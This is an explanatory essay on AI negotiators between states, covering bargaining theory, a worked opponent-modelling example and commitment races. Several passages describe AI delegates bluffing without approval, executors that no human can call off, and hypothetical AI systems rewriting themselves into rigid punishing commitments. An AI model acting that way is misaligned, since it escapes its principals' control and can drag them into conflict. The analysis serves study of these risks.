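# AI negotiators as a means of coercion, deception and rushed commitments between states

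## What AI bargaining skill is, and how states use threats and promises

AI bargaining skill is an AI system's ability to get good terms for the people it represents from a party whose interests only partly match theirs. It includes predicting what the other party wants, believes and will accept (opponent modelling), trading arguments and offers, and making promises and threats that the other party believes. Computer scientists were building automated negotiators in the 1990s, many of which exchanged offers in special-purpose formal languages. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can bargain in ordinary prose, which opens up work that used to need a diplomat. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that such systems will act as advisers or negotiators in high-stakes military decisions. They note that Palantir,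 a data-analysis company, has already developed language-model tools for military planning.

Company lawyers can usually rely on courts to enforce a contract, but no court or police force stands above states to hold them to what they sign. Each side can also resort to military force. Threats are therefore an ordinary part of how states deal with each other.

Coercion means getting another party to act or hold back by threatening harm, as when a state warns a neighbour that it will cut off the gas unless the neighbour drops a trade agreement. Deterrence is coercion meant to prevent something that has not yet happened. NATO's members, for example, deter an invasion by pledging to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Compellence is meant to change what the target is already doing, as in 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles.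 A threat is credible if the target thinks it is likely enough to be carried out that it is worth considering. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but it made the United States' threat to fight for the city more credible, because an attack would have killed Americans.

A bluff is a signal of strength or intent that the sender knows to be false. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, bluffed in the late 1950s when he boasted of a long-range missile force that he did not have. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or limits and the other does not. For example, a government usually has a better idea than its enemy of how many casualties its public will bear. A commitment is a step that removes some of a side's own later options, or attaches a penalty to them, so that others will adjust to it. A government makes a commitment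 when it ratifies a defence treaty that it could not abandon without damaging its reputation.

### Why states fight when a deal would serve both better

Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and save the lives and money lost in fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) proved that there is always some deal both sides prefer to war, given three fairly mild assumptions: both governments recognise that there is one true probability of either side winning, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and the thing in dispute can be divided. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the governments from finding such a deal or from trusting it. Saying that a government expected to gain from the war, or that nothing in international politics prevents wars, explains little.

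One obstacle to a peaceful deal is that governments have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If two governments shared what they knew about their armies and their resolve, they would see which deals were better than fighting. But each wants better terms, and a government gets them by looking more willing to fight than it is. Fearon modelled this with a state that can announce which interests it would fight for before its rival decides how much to take. If the state loses nothing by making the announcement, a timid government and a resolute one will both say whatever makes the rival take least, so the rival learns nothing and the risk of war doesn't change.

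Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany stood behind Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He also pretended to accept a British proposal for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back off.

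Governments can make others believe them by doing something a less determined government would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking their leaders' standing at home. These signals are informative largely because they are dangerous. Fearon concludes that a rational state may knowingly run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, and that such signals can even make war more likely. So an AI system that writes more eloquent diplomatic notes does not thereby give the reader more reason to believe them.

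Military strength can be as hard to reveal as resolve. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to trust Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan would have made its plan less likely to work by explaining it.

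Two governments can also understand each other perfectly and still fight, because neither can rely on the other to keep the bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man who wrongly trusts the other is killed and can't retaliate.

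Fearon thinks preventive war is the more common version in international politics. A rising state can promise moderate demands, but its declining rival knows that it will have reason to ask for more once it is stronger. If the coming loss of power is large compared with the costs of war, the declining state does better to attack now. On this account, it fears a future attack less than the peace it would have to accept. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait as a preventive war to stop Iraq from gaining bargaining power through oil. A rising state can sometimes avoid such a war by handing over part of the source of its new strength.

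Fearon considers a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be split, and finds it weak, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. He deliberately treats states as rational and unified, and sets aside leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, though he regards such leaders as very important in practice. His historical cases make the two mechanisms plausible but do not establish how often each one operates. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to rivalry over artificial superintelligence, and argues that distrust of future promises, more than hidden information, could drive a state to strike before its rival develops it.

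### Power from tying one's own hands

When others doubt a government's threats and promises, it can gain by making itself unable to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which examines how bargainers divide gains rather than how they enlarge them. Any price between the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept is better for both than no sale, so each would give way if sure that the other would not. Schelling concluded that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

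Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer will not convince the seller just by saying he will go no higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. Governments can similarly gain leverage from limits on what they can concede. If the law limits the tariffs an American president can offer, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, the president can hold a position that a president free to compromise would have to give up. Leaders can also stir up public opinion at home until they cannot make concessions, and then cite that opinion in negotiations.

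The usual picture of this is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the first driver's listed first in each pair.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

With these numbers, a driver does better to keep going only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve. That is a lot of confidence to have in a stranger, which is why a visible commitment is so effective. In Schelling's version, one driver speeds up until he cannot stop. Once the other realises this, he must either swerve or crash, so he swerves. A nuclear crisis has much the same structure, since each government wants the other to back down and both dread the war that follows if neither does.

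The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't notice that the first can no longer stop, and the first driver has then lost the means to save himself. If both drivers do it, they crash. The hurry to be first can turn into a commitment race, in which both sides bind themselves too early and to incompatible demands. Schelling also warned against equating bargaining power with intelligence or skill in debate, since a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. Similarly, a crude program that nobody can argue with could extract more than a clever one that can be persuaded.

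### Adviser, delegate, executor

Schelling noticed that using a representative can make it easier to commit. A negotiator can send an agent who visibly cannot change his instructions, or hand the matter to someone whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who would not suffer its consequences. A government that uses AI in its diplomacy makes a similar choice, and the danger depends on how much it delegates to the AI.

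An AI adviser estimates what the other government will accept, drafts messages and suggests moves, while human officials make the decisions. The danger most closely tied to this role is that officials adopt the system's misjudgements. For example, the system may overestimate the chance that a threat will work, and officials who are short of time may act on that estimate. Hammond and colleagues point out that having a human in the loop does not guarantee control, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. They also note that a robust system that takes in large amounts of information and reports its uncertainty accurately might avoid errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse.

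An AI delegate does the bargaining itself, within limits its government sets. Its main dangers are deception and exploitation. The system may bluff in its government's name in ways no official approved, or an opponent may find a pattern in its behaviour and use it to win concessions. Training is one source of such weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues warn that training a negotiating system against too narrow a range of counterparts can make it catastrophically overconfident in high-stakes talks.

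An AI executor carries out a threat or promise without any further human decision, and it is dangerous because nobody can call it off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a precursor, the Perimeter system or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had disabled its leaders. Hammond and colleagues observe that such threats may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Governments therefore have a reason to remove the human, but doing so leaves nobody to catch a false alarm. An executor can also hold a government to its promises, sometimes better than people can. For example, a system could commit to erasing secrets it has seen, whereas a human inspector cannot forget at will.

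These roles overlap more than their names suggest. For example, an adviser is effectively a delegate if officials always accept its recommendations.

### One set of skills for cooperation and coercion

Much of the hope for AI diplomacy comes from research on cooperative AI, which tries to build systems that help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) organises this research around the skills of understanding others, communicating with them and making commitments, and the institutions that support these skills. It draws on Fearon's division between failures caused by missing information and failures where the parties know everything but cannot trust each other. Better understanding and communication can repair only the first kind.

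The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Talking does not change this, but if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating too. Such conditional commitments are hard to construct. Dafoe and colleagues say this is probably because they tie a party to a complicated pattern of behaviour. Software could follow such a pattern more easily than a cabinet can.

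Each of these skills also serves the opposite purpose. A negotiator who understands what the other side needs can design a deal that it will accept, but can also see where it is vulnerable. Commitment makes both promises and threats more credible. Communication is the most awkward of the three. To cooperate with a party whose interests partly conflict with its own, a system has to learn to send messages that others believe are honest and to tell whether theirs are, and a liar needs the same abilities. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion a little more widely than is usual for bargaining, to include the use of force as well as threats, but their argument does not depend on this. They add that some coercion supports cooperation, as when a contract works because each party exposes itself to punishment for breaking it.

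On balance they lean towards optimism. They hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off. This is partly because gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill mostly cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about where they were relative to each other. They admit that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, citing the restraint that nuclear powers have shown towards each other.

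That last step looks doubtful in light of Fearon's and Schelling's work. Equal skill on both sides does not remove the motive to misrepresent one's resolve or stop both drivers from committing at once. The skill may also not be "widely shared", since one government in a rivalry may get the better system first. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the harms would outweigh the gains, and suggest looking for tools that favour cooperation: trusted mediators, hardware that can verify what it has observed, and commitments that, like contracts, need every party's consent.

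Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination is when systems that share a goal fail to cooperate. Conflict is when systems with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is when systems cooperate but people don't want them to, as when pricing programs that should be competing work together. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among parties whose interests partly clash that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and ruined fisheries. It also includes an impasse, where the parties fail to agree and both end up worse off than under some available deal, even if nobody makes a threat.

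Under conflict they list social dilemmas (in which private incentives pull against the common good), military uses, and coercion and extortion. The last category includes threats against AI systems that act for people, for instance by hacking a system to limit its resources. They treat commitment separately, as one of seven factors that can lead to these failures, and call it "dual-use", as Dafoe and colleagues in effect had. Their clearest example is ransomware, where a criminal who has locked a victim's files is more likely to be paid if he can credibly commit to restoring them.

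They also argue that alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its operators intend, cannot by itself prevent conflict among systems whose operators want different things. Two AI delegates that faithfully served their own governments could still deadlock over a border, for the same reasons Fearon gave for human diplomats.

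## Theory: what better prediction of an opponent does to bargaining

Political scientists still follow Fearon in treating private information as a major cause of war. Kristopher Ramsay's review article *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017) ranks it with commitment problems as one of the two major causes of costly conflict. A perfect opponent-modelling system would make war less likely, at least in the simplest models, because it would reveal to one government what the other is hiding. A system that is only fairly good can make war more likely, as some simple arithmetic shows.

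### A worked example

Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, such as a stretch of disputed seabed. All the numbers here are illustrative. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts what is left or fights. War is worth 0.40 to A, allowing for the chance of losing and the cost of fighting. It is worth 0.50 to B, minus B's cost of fighting, which is 0.05 if B is tough and 0.30 if B is weak. Only B knows whether it is tough or weak.

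A tough B therefore expects 0.45 from war and a weak B expects 0.20. If B accepts any split that is at least as good for it as war, A can take up to 0.55 from a tough B and up to 0.80 from a weak one.

A thinks B is weak with probability 0.3. If A demands 0.55, B accepts whether it is weak or tough, and A gets 0.55. If A demands 0.80, a weak B accepts and a tough B fights, so A expects 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.52. A therefore does better by demanding 0.55, and there is no war. The larger demand would be better for A only if A thought B was weak with a probability above 0.375, because it gains A 0.25 against a weak B and loses it 0.15 against a tough one.

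If A has an AI adviser that reads B's type correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever type B is, the adviser will report "weak" correctly for 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of all Bs and wrongly for 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent. So when the adviser reports "weak", the chance that B really is weak is 24/38, or about 63 per cent. This is well above 37.5 per cent, so A demands 0.80. When the adviser reports "tough", the chance that B is weak drops to about 10 per cent and A sticks to 0.55.

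A's average take is now 0.24 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.589, up from 0.55, so A is right to use the adviser. But the chance of war rises from zero to 14 per cent, because the adviser sometimes mistakes a tough B for a weak one, and A then demands 0.80 and B fights.

The same calculation works for any accuracy *a*. A acts on a prediction of "weak" only if 0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)) is more than 0.375, that is, if *a* is above about 58 per cent. Above that threshold, the chance of war is 0.7(1 − *a*).

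| Adviser's accuracy | Chance of war | A's average payoff | Weak B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 60% | 28% | 0.553 | 0.300 |
| 70% | 21% | 0.571 | 0.275 |
| 80% | 14% | 0.589 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 7% | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.625 | 0.200 |

As the adviser improves, the risk of war stays at zero until A starts to trust the readings, jumps to about 29 per cent at that point, and then falls in a straight line. At 60 per cent accuracy, just past the jump, A earns only an extra 0.003 and goes to war in more than a quarter of disputes. It accepts this because its gains from weak opponents just about cover what it loses by fighting tough ones.

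At 100 per cent accuracy the wars stop, and A gets 0.625 on average. B's average falls from 0.45 to 0.375. Weak Bs bear the whole loss, getting 0.20 instead of 0.45, while a tough B gets 0.45 at every accuracy, whether it settles or fights. So a better but imperfect adviser can cause war where there was none, and a perfect one brings peace but gives the gains to A. Asked in advance, B would not want A to have the adviser at any accuracy above 58 per cent.

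### When the same adviser prevents wars

The result of the example depends heavily on A being cautious at the start. If A instead thinks B is as likely to be weak as tough, A demands 0.80 without an adviser, because that gamble is worth 0.60 and the safe demand only 0.55. Half of all disputes then end in war. With the 80 per cent adviser, A lowers its demand to 0.55 whenever the reading is "tough", so war happens only when the adviser misreads a tough B, which is 10 per cent of the time. The same adviser that introduced a risk of war in the first case removes most of it in this one. The effect of an opponent model on the risk of war therefore depends on what its owner would have demanded without it.

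Formal work on war and information supports the dangerous half of this, with qualifications. The closest match is *Learning to Fight* (2015), by the political scientist Mark Fey. It sets up the same kind of single take-it-or-leave-it demand, but the hidden quantity is the chance of winning instead of the cost of fighting. The country making the demand starts out treating every probability of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then gets a piece of news that is more likely to be good when its true chances are better. Fey mainly has skirmishes in mind as the source of this news, but he also allows for espionage and war games, and an AI forecast would fit as well.

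Either kind of news leaves the country less uncertain. But if the two sides' combined costs of war are less than a quarter of the prize, bad news raises the risk of war. The country softens its demand, but not enough to offset the greater likelihood that its opponent is strong. If the combined costs are above three quarters of the prize and the country's own costs are not too small, good news raises the risk because the country demands more. Good and bad news are equally likely, so in both ranges learning something has an even chance of making war more likely.

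That result is weaker than it may sound. With combined costs of 0.2, Fey's formulas give an 80 per cent chance of war without news, 84 per cent after bad news and about 67 per cent after good news, and the average of the last two is below 80. If the costs are split evenly, news raises the average risk only when combined costs exceed about nine tenths of the prize, where the risk without news is already 10 per cent or less. As in the worked example, news raises the average risk where the demander would otherwise have been careful.

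More signals don't quickly solve the problem. Fey proves that, however many signals the country receives, there are costs of war at which they will probably make it more likely to fight than if it had learned nothing. With five signals and combined costs below about 0.12 of the prize, the chance that they make it more likely to fight is at least one in six. For any given costs, the risk of war goes to zero, as it does with the perfect adviser, only as the number of signals grows without limit.

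Fey also tested whether allowing a second offer would prevent war. The demander makes an opening offer and, if the other side refuses, receives its news and then makes a final offer. Weak opponents do not settle early, even though the news may expose them, because the demander knows that only the weakest would accept an early deal and sets its opening offer accordingly. The outcome is the same as with one offer.

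By contrast, in an earlier model by William Reed, reducing a country's uncertainty makes war less likely if its best guess stays the same. Fey replies that real news also changes the best guess, and with it the country's demand. An AI system that only made a country more confident in what it already believed would be harmless in Reed's model, but countries would have little reason to buy one. Fey cites one study that found little support for the idea that battles end wars by conveying information, and another that found preliminary support for a link between lower uncertainty and less conflict. He thinks we should expect mixed results if information sometimes prevents conflict and sometimes causes it.

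A government could also use AI to learn its own military strength, for example by simulating thousands of campaigns. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) models a country that is about to receive an offer and can first pay to learn its own strength in secret. States already do something similar through weapons tests and exercises. According to the paper, Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. If learning is very expensive, the country doesn't learn, the other side offers just enough for the country to accept, and there is peace. If learning is cheap, the country always learns and sometimes fights. War is most likely when the cost of learning is moderate.

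The reason is that the country making the offer can no longer tell whether its opponent has assessed its own strength. In some conditions the best offer to an informed opponent is a low one, which a weak opponent will accept because it knows that it is weak. An opponent that hasn't assessed its strength will refuse the same offer and fight, so self-knowledge can prevent a war. The danger in this model is greatest at a middling level of learning, much as it is at a middling level of accuracy in the worked example, but the mechanism is different, and here the country receiving the offer does the learning.

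### Hiding from the predictor

So far, B has done nothing to stop A's adviser from working out whether it is weak or tough. But a weak B gets 0.45 if A thinks it is tough and 0.20 if A learns it is weak, so it would give up as much as 0.25, a quarter of everything at stake, to hide its weakness.

In *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, a short Belfer Center article from May 2024, Gerald McMahon imagines foreign ministries and intelligence agencies building avatars of rival leaders from their speeches, videos, emails and phone calls. Officials could rehearse a negotiation against the avatar or test how the leader would probably respond to a strategy. McMahon allows that this might bring an era of transparency and stability, but he also thinks that leaders who found themselves predictable would try to "scramble the algorithm". They might plan deceptions with the same AI tools, restrict access to anything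 that shows how they think, and put out noise. They might also accept losses in a trade deal or a conflict to gain a later advantage, or follow strategies from AI systems that no analyst would anticipate.

McMahon compares the situation to Liu Cixin's novels, in which aliens can observe everything on Earth and humanity defends itself by appointing a few people whose plans exist only in their own heads. The piece is speculative, and he says the technology may be a long way off. He offers no case of a government doing any of this to defeat an AI model of its leader, but the incentive he describes does follow from the bargaining model.

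Whether concealment makes war more likely depends on which type of B it causes the adviser to misread. With an adviser that is 95 per cent accurate, the chance of war is 3.5 per cent. If weak Bs learn to pass for tough half the time and nothing else changes, A collects less, but the chance of war stays at 3.5 per cent because war occurs only when the adviser mistakes a tough B for a weak one.

General secrecy, by contrast, makes a government harder to read whether it is tough or weak, because it closes off leaders' data and floods the record with noise. If this lowers the adviser's accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent for both types, the chance of war rises from 3.5 to 21 per cent. B will still choose secrecy if it has to set its policy before it knows whether it will be tough or weak in the next dispute, because its expected payoff is about 0.398 with the less accurate adviser and 0.379 with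 the more accurate one.

If B could push the accuracy below 58 per cent, A would stop relying on the readings and go back to demanding 0.55, and peace would return on the old terms. The harm therefore comes from concealment that only partly succeeds. A wants accuracy to rise and B wants it to fall, and nothing in the model prevents it from settling in the harmful range between.

The outcome is worse if A doesn't notice the noise. Suppose A believes its adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, but B's noise has made it no more accurate than a coin toss. A will still demand 0.80 whenever the adviser reports "weak". War then follows in 35 per cent of disputes, and A averages 0.535, which is less than it got with no adviser. A could easily make this mistake with an adviser tested only against opponents who weren't trying to fool it, and the warning from Hammond and colleagues about overconfidence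 after narrow training applies directly.

In the worked example, a tough B has no reason to correct a misreading, since it gets 0.45 whether or not A recognises it. Outside the example, it may have good reason to keep quiet, as Japan did in 1904. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori make a broader case in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (2008). In their models, neither state has any secrets at the start. Both invest in their armed forces and then bargain, and both have an incentive to keep the other guessing about exactly how strong they have become, even though this creates a risk of war. If that is right, the secrecy AI has to see through is deliberate, and states would produce more of it as their rivals' intelligence improved.

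### What no bargaining procedure can guarantee

Part of the trouble in the worked example is that A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight. A different procedure would do better. According to *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), if governments are hiding only how much a war would hurt them, they will always prefer a division in proportion to each side's chance of winning over fighting, however much or little war would hurt them. An impartial mediator can propose that division, and both sides will accept it.

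In the worked example each side has an even chance of winning, so the mediator's division gives each side half. Both A and a tough B prefer 0.50 to war, and a weak B prefers it even more strongly. The division is also self-enforcing, provided neither side gains by striking first. But A gets 0.50 from the mediator and 0.55 or more by making its own demand, so an A that can make its demand first does not want mediation, and a good adviser makes it even less willing.

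If the hidden information is military strength, no procedure can guarantee peace. Suppose, again only for illustration, that B would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, that A thinks the two equally likely, and that fighting costs each side 0.05. A strong B expects 0.75 from war. A settlement that always keeps the peace must give every B at least 0.75, because if strong Bs got more than weak ones, weak Bs would say they were strong. That leaves A with at most 0.25. But A expects 0.75 from fighting a weak B and 0.15 from fighting a strong one, which averages 0.45, so A would rather fight. The only way to stop weak Bs from exaggerating is to attach some risk of war to claiming the larger share. Baliga and Sjöström take this as support for the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars come from disagreements about the balance of power.

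*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under the following conditions, no way of bargaining can ensure that an object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. The buyer and seller each know what the object is worth to themselves but have only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere in some range. The ranges overlap, so it isn't certain beforehand that a sale makes sense. Either party can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money.

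The proof covers every possible way of bargaining because of a result called the revelation principle. For any procedure, however many rounds of offers, threats and bluffs it has, one can work out how a rational buyer and seller would behave, then build an equivalent procedure in which each tells a broker his true value in confidence and the broker bluffs for him. Neither has a reason to lie to the broker, who already bluffs as he would have chosen to himself. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to examine only procedures in which honesty is each party's best policy. In these, the buyer must be left some profit as a reward for not understating his value, and the seller for not overstating his. The proof shows that these rewards add up to more than the trade produces.

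The shortfall can be large. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 to make every worthwhile sale happen, which is as much as the two could expect to gain from all those sales. Without outside money, even the best procedure sells the object only if the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller does. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same moment and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Each shades his price in his own favour. A seller who values the object at 0.50 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer who values it at 0.60 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. About 44 per cent of the pairs who would gain by trading fail to trade, but they are the pairs with the least to gain, and the lost value is about 16 per cent of the total.

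So two AI delegates, however fluent and quick, can still miss a deal that both governments would accept, as long as each keeps its government's limit private and may walk away. Better drafting, more rounds and cleverer proposals don't remove this risk, because the theorem already allows for them. The theorem covers impasse but not war. If a sale fails, the seller keeps the object, whereas failed negotiations between states can lead to fighting.

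Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also has limits. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with equal probability, a fixed price of 2 produces every sale worth making. This resembles the worked example, where one division suits everybody. The original proof also concerns a single object, while *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) points out that international agreements deal with several connected policies at once. Figueroa still regards private information as a serious obstacle to agreements that would benefit both sides. The most important limit is that the parties in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model can't prove their claims about their values.

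### Disclosure on conditions

If B could prove it was tough, A would not demand 0.80 from B. Economists have long known that when parties can prove their private information, all of it can come out, a result called unravelling. The party with the best news proves it, which makes those who stay silent look worse. The best of those then proves its news too, and so on, until only the weakest has nothing to gain by doing so.

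Proving strength can be too risky, however, if it also reveals a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second could let in inspectors, but its army also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors would see where. The first country would lose more from a surprise attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it will attack only if an inspection has shown it the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, receive a demand meant for a weak one, and fight, even though both countries would have preferred a deal and could have revealed everything.

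Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each side hands its decisions to a device, in practice a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before acting. The program reveals its owner's secrets only if the other program is also set to reveal and to carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing to that party and carries out a punishment. The strong country can then let a counterpart inspect it, because that counterpart is already bound not to exploit the weak point.

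They prove that with such devices the parties can reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include every one that wastes no possible gain, and therefore some deals that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for parties who can only talk.

The problem is circular because each program's choice depends on the other's. Each program could cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then any difference in the code would prevent cooperation. The paper adapts an idea from the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in which each program simulates the other, which in turn simulates the first. At every level there is a small chance that the program cooperates without simulating further, which ends the chain and leads the programs at the levels above to cooperate too. A shared source of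 random numbers makes the programs stop at the same level. An opponent can occasionally exploit the unconditional cooperation, but the amount it can gain shrinks as the chance of stopping does.

The assumptions are demanding. Disclosures have to be verifiable, so that a program can withhold a secret but can't give out a false one. Each side must be able to confirm that the code it has examined is the code that will act, without reading the other's secrets in it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping secrets in a separate module, or placing copies of both programs in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. The conditional commitments must also hold when the time comes to carry them out. Di Giovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor AI systems today have the required transparency and ability to commit, and they present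 the result as an ideal to work towards. They add that neural networks trained separately, by developers who haven't coordinated, may be unable to understand each other's commitments at all. Rival governments' systems would be the most likely to be trained this way.

Verification is a particular problem between states. A program can reliably disclose its own parameters, but one state has to enter facts such as the number of missiles in a silo, and the other state has to believe the entry.

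Even together, these measures do not settle who gains. In the worked example, if a tough B can prove its toughness, A will conclude that any B that doesn't is weak, and demand 0.80. As with the perfect adviser, there is no war and a weak B gets 0.20. A government that expects to be the weak party in its next few disputes has little reason to help build such a system unless the terms are fixed in its favour beforehand. Di Giovanni and Clifton's result is compatible with this division, an even split and many others, but gives no reason to choose among them. They acknowledge that the parties would have to coordinate on a target, and that several may be efficient and arguably fair. If two devices are set to different targets, each will classify the other as unacceptable and carry out its punishment, so the parties are back in a commitment race.

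## Theory: why fast and firm commitments can end in disaster

A commitment race can start whenever each side can bind itself and gains by doing so before the other does, even if they have no scheme for sharing secrets. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of going first pushes parties to commit before they have thought about what they are committing to.

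### Why the first to bind itself gains

Kokotajlo uses the term consequentialists for agents that choose every action by its expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, even if the other party created the danger on purpose, because by then giving in has better expected consequences than resisting.

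When two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first can set the terms, like the driver in a game of Chicken who can no longer stop. An agent can also deter threats by committing never to yield, but this works only if it commits before the other agent has made a threat that can't be withdrawn.

Reputation usually keeps this in check. A child who hands over his lunch money can expect more demands, so he has a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo thinks reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high or few others are watching.

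"First" here refers to the order in which the parties learn of each other's commitments, not to clock time. A party that learns of the other's commitment before making its own has to adapt, so the race rewards haste. A party that thought for longer would make a better commitment, but in thinking about its rival it might discover what the rival has already committed to, and so lose its chance to go first. All the parties would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by going early.

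In his example of a disaster, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war, though both only wanted to protect themselves.

Two reasonable rules can divide a shared river very differently. Suppose the upstream country gains in proportion to the water it takes, up to the whole river, while the downstream country has fields for only half the water and gains nothing from more. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which here gives each country half the water. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both countries the same fraction of the most they could gain, which here gives the upstream country two thirds of the water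 and the downstream country one third. If each commits to the rule that gives it more water, their claims add up to about 117 per cent of the river.

Kokotajlo labelled the post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and wrote in his conclusion that he was not certain the problem was big. By September 2020 he had added that he thought it was one of the most important things to think about. The post has no formal model, so it doesn't show how often such a race would end badly, or what would make that more likely.

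### A commitment game with numbers

In a simple game with illustrative numbers, two sides are dividing something worth 1. Each can commit to demanding 0.7 or hold back. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If only one commits, the other settles for 0.3. If both commit, they reach an impasse and get nothing.

| | B holds back | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| A commits | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

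Suppose neither side can see what the other is doing, and B commits with probability *p*. On average A gets 0.7(1 − *p*) by committing and 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p* by holding back. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so in the symmetric equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, each commits 40 per cent of the time. Both commit in 16 per cent of cases, and each gets 0.42 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither could commit.

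The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always commits and the other always yields, but it gives two equal sides no basis for deciding which of them should yield. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that in Chicken each player may expect the equilibrium that favours it, and will then reject an even split because it thinks it can do better. Players may also claim to expect that equilibrium as a bargaining tactic. If both sides in this game are confident that the other will yield, both commit and both get nothing.

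Now suppose A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing. If A commits, B gets 0.3 by yielding and nothing by committing, so it yields. If A holds back, B commits and takes 0.7. A therefore commits, and the result is 0.7 to 0.3 every time. There is no impasse and no value is lost, but moving first is now worth 0.4 more than moving second, so both sides have a strong reason to get faster.

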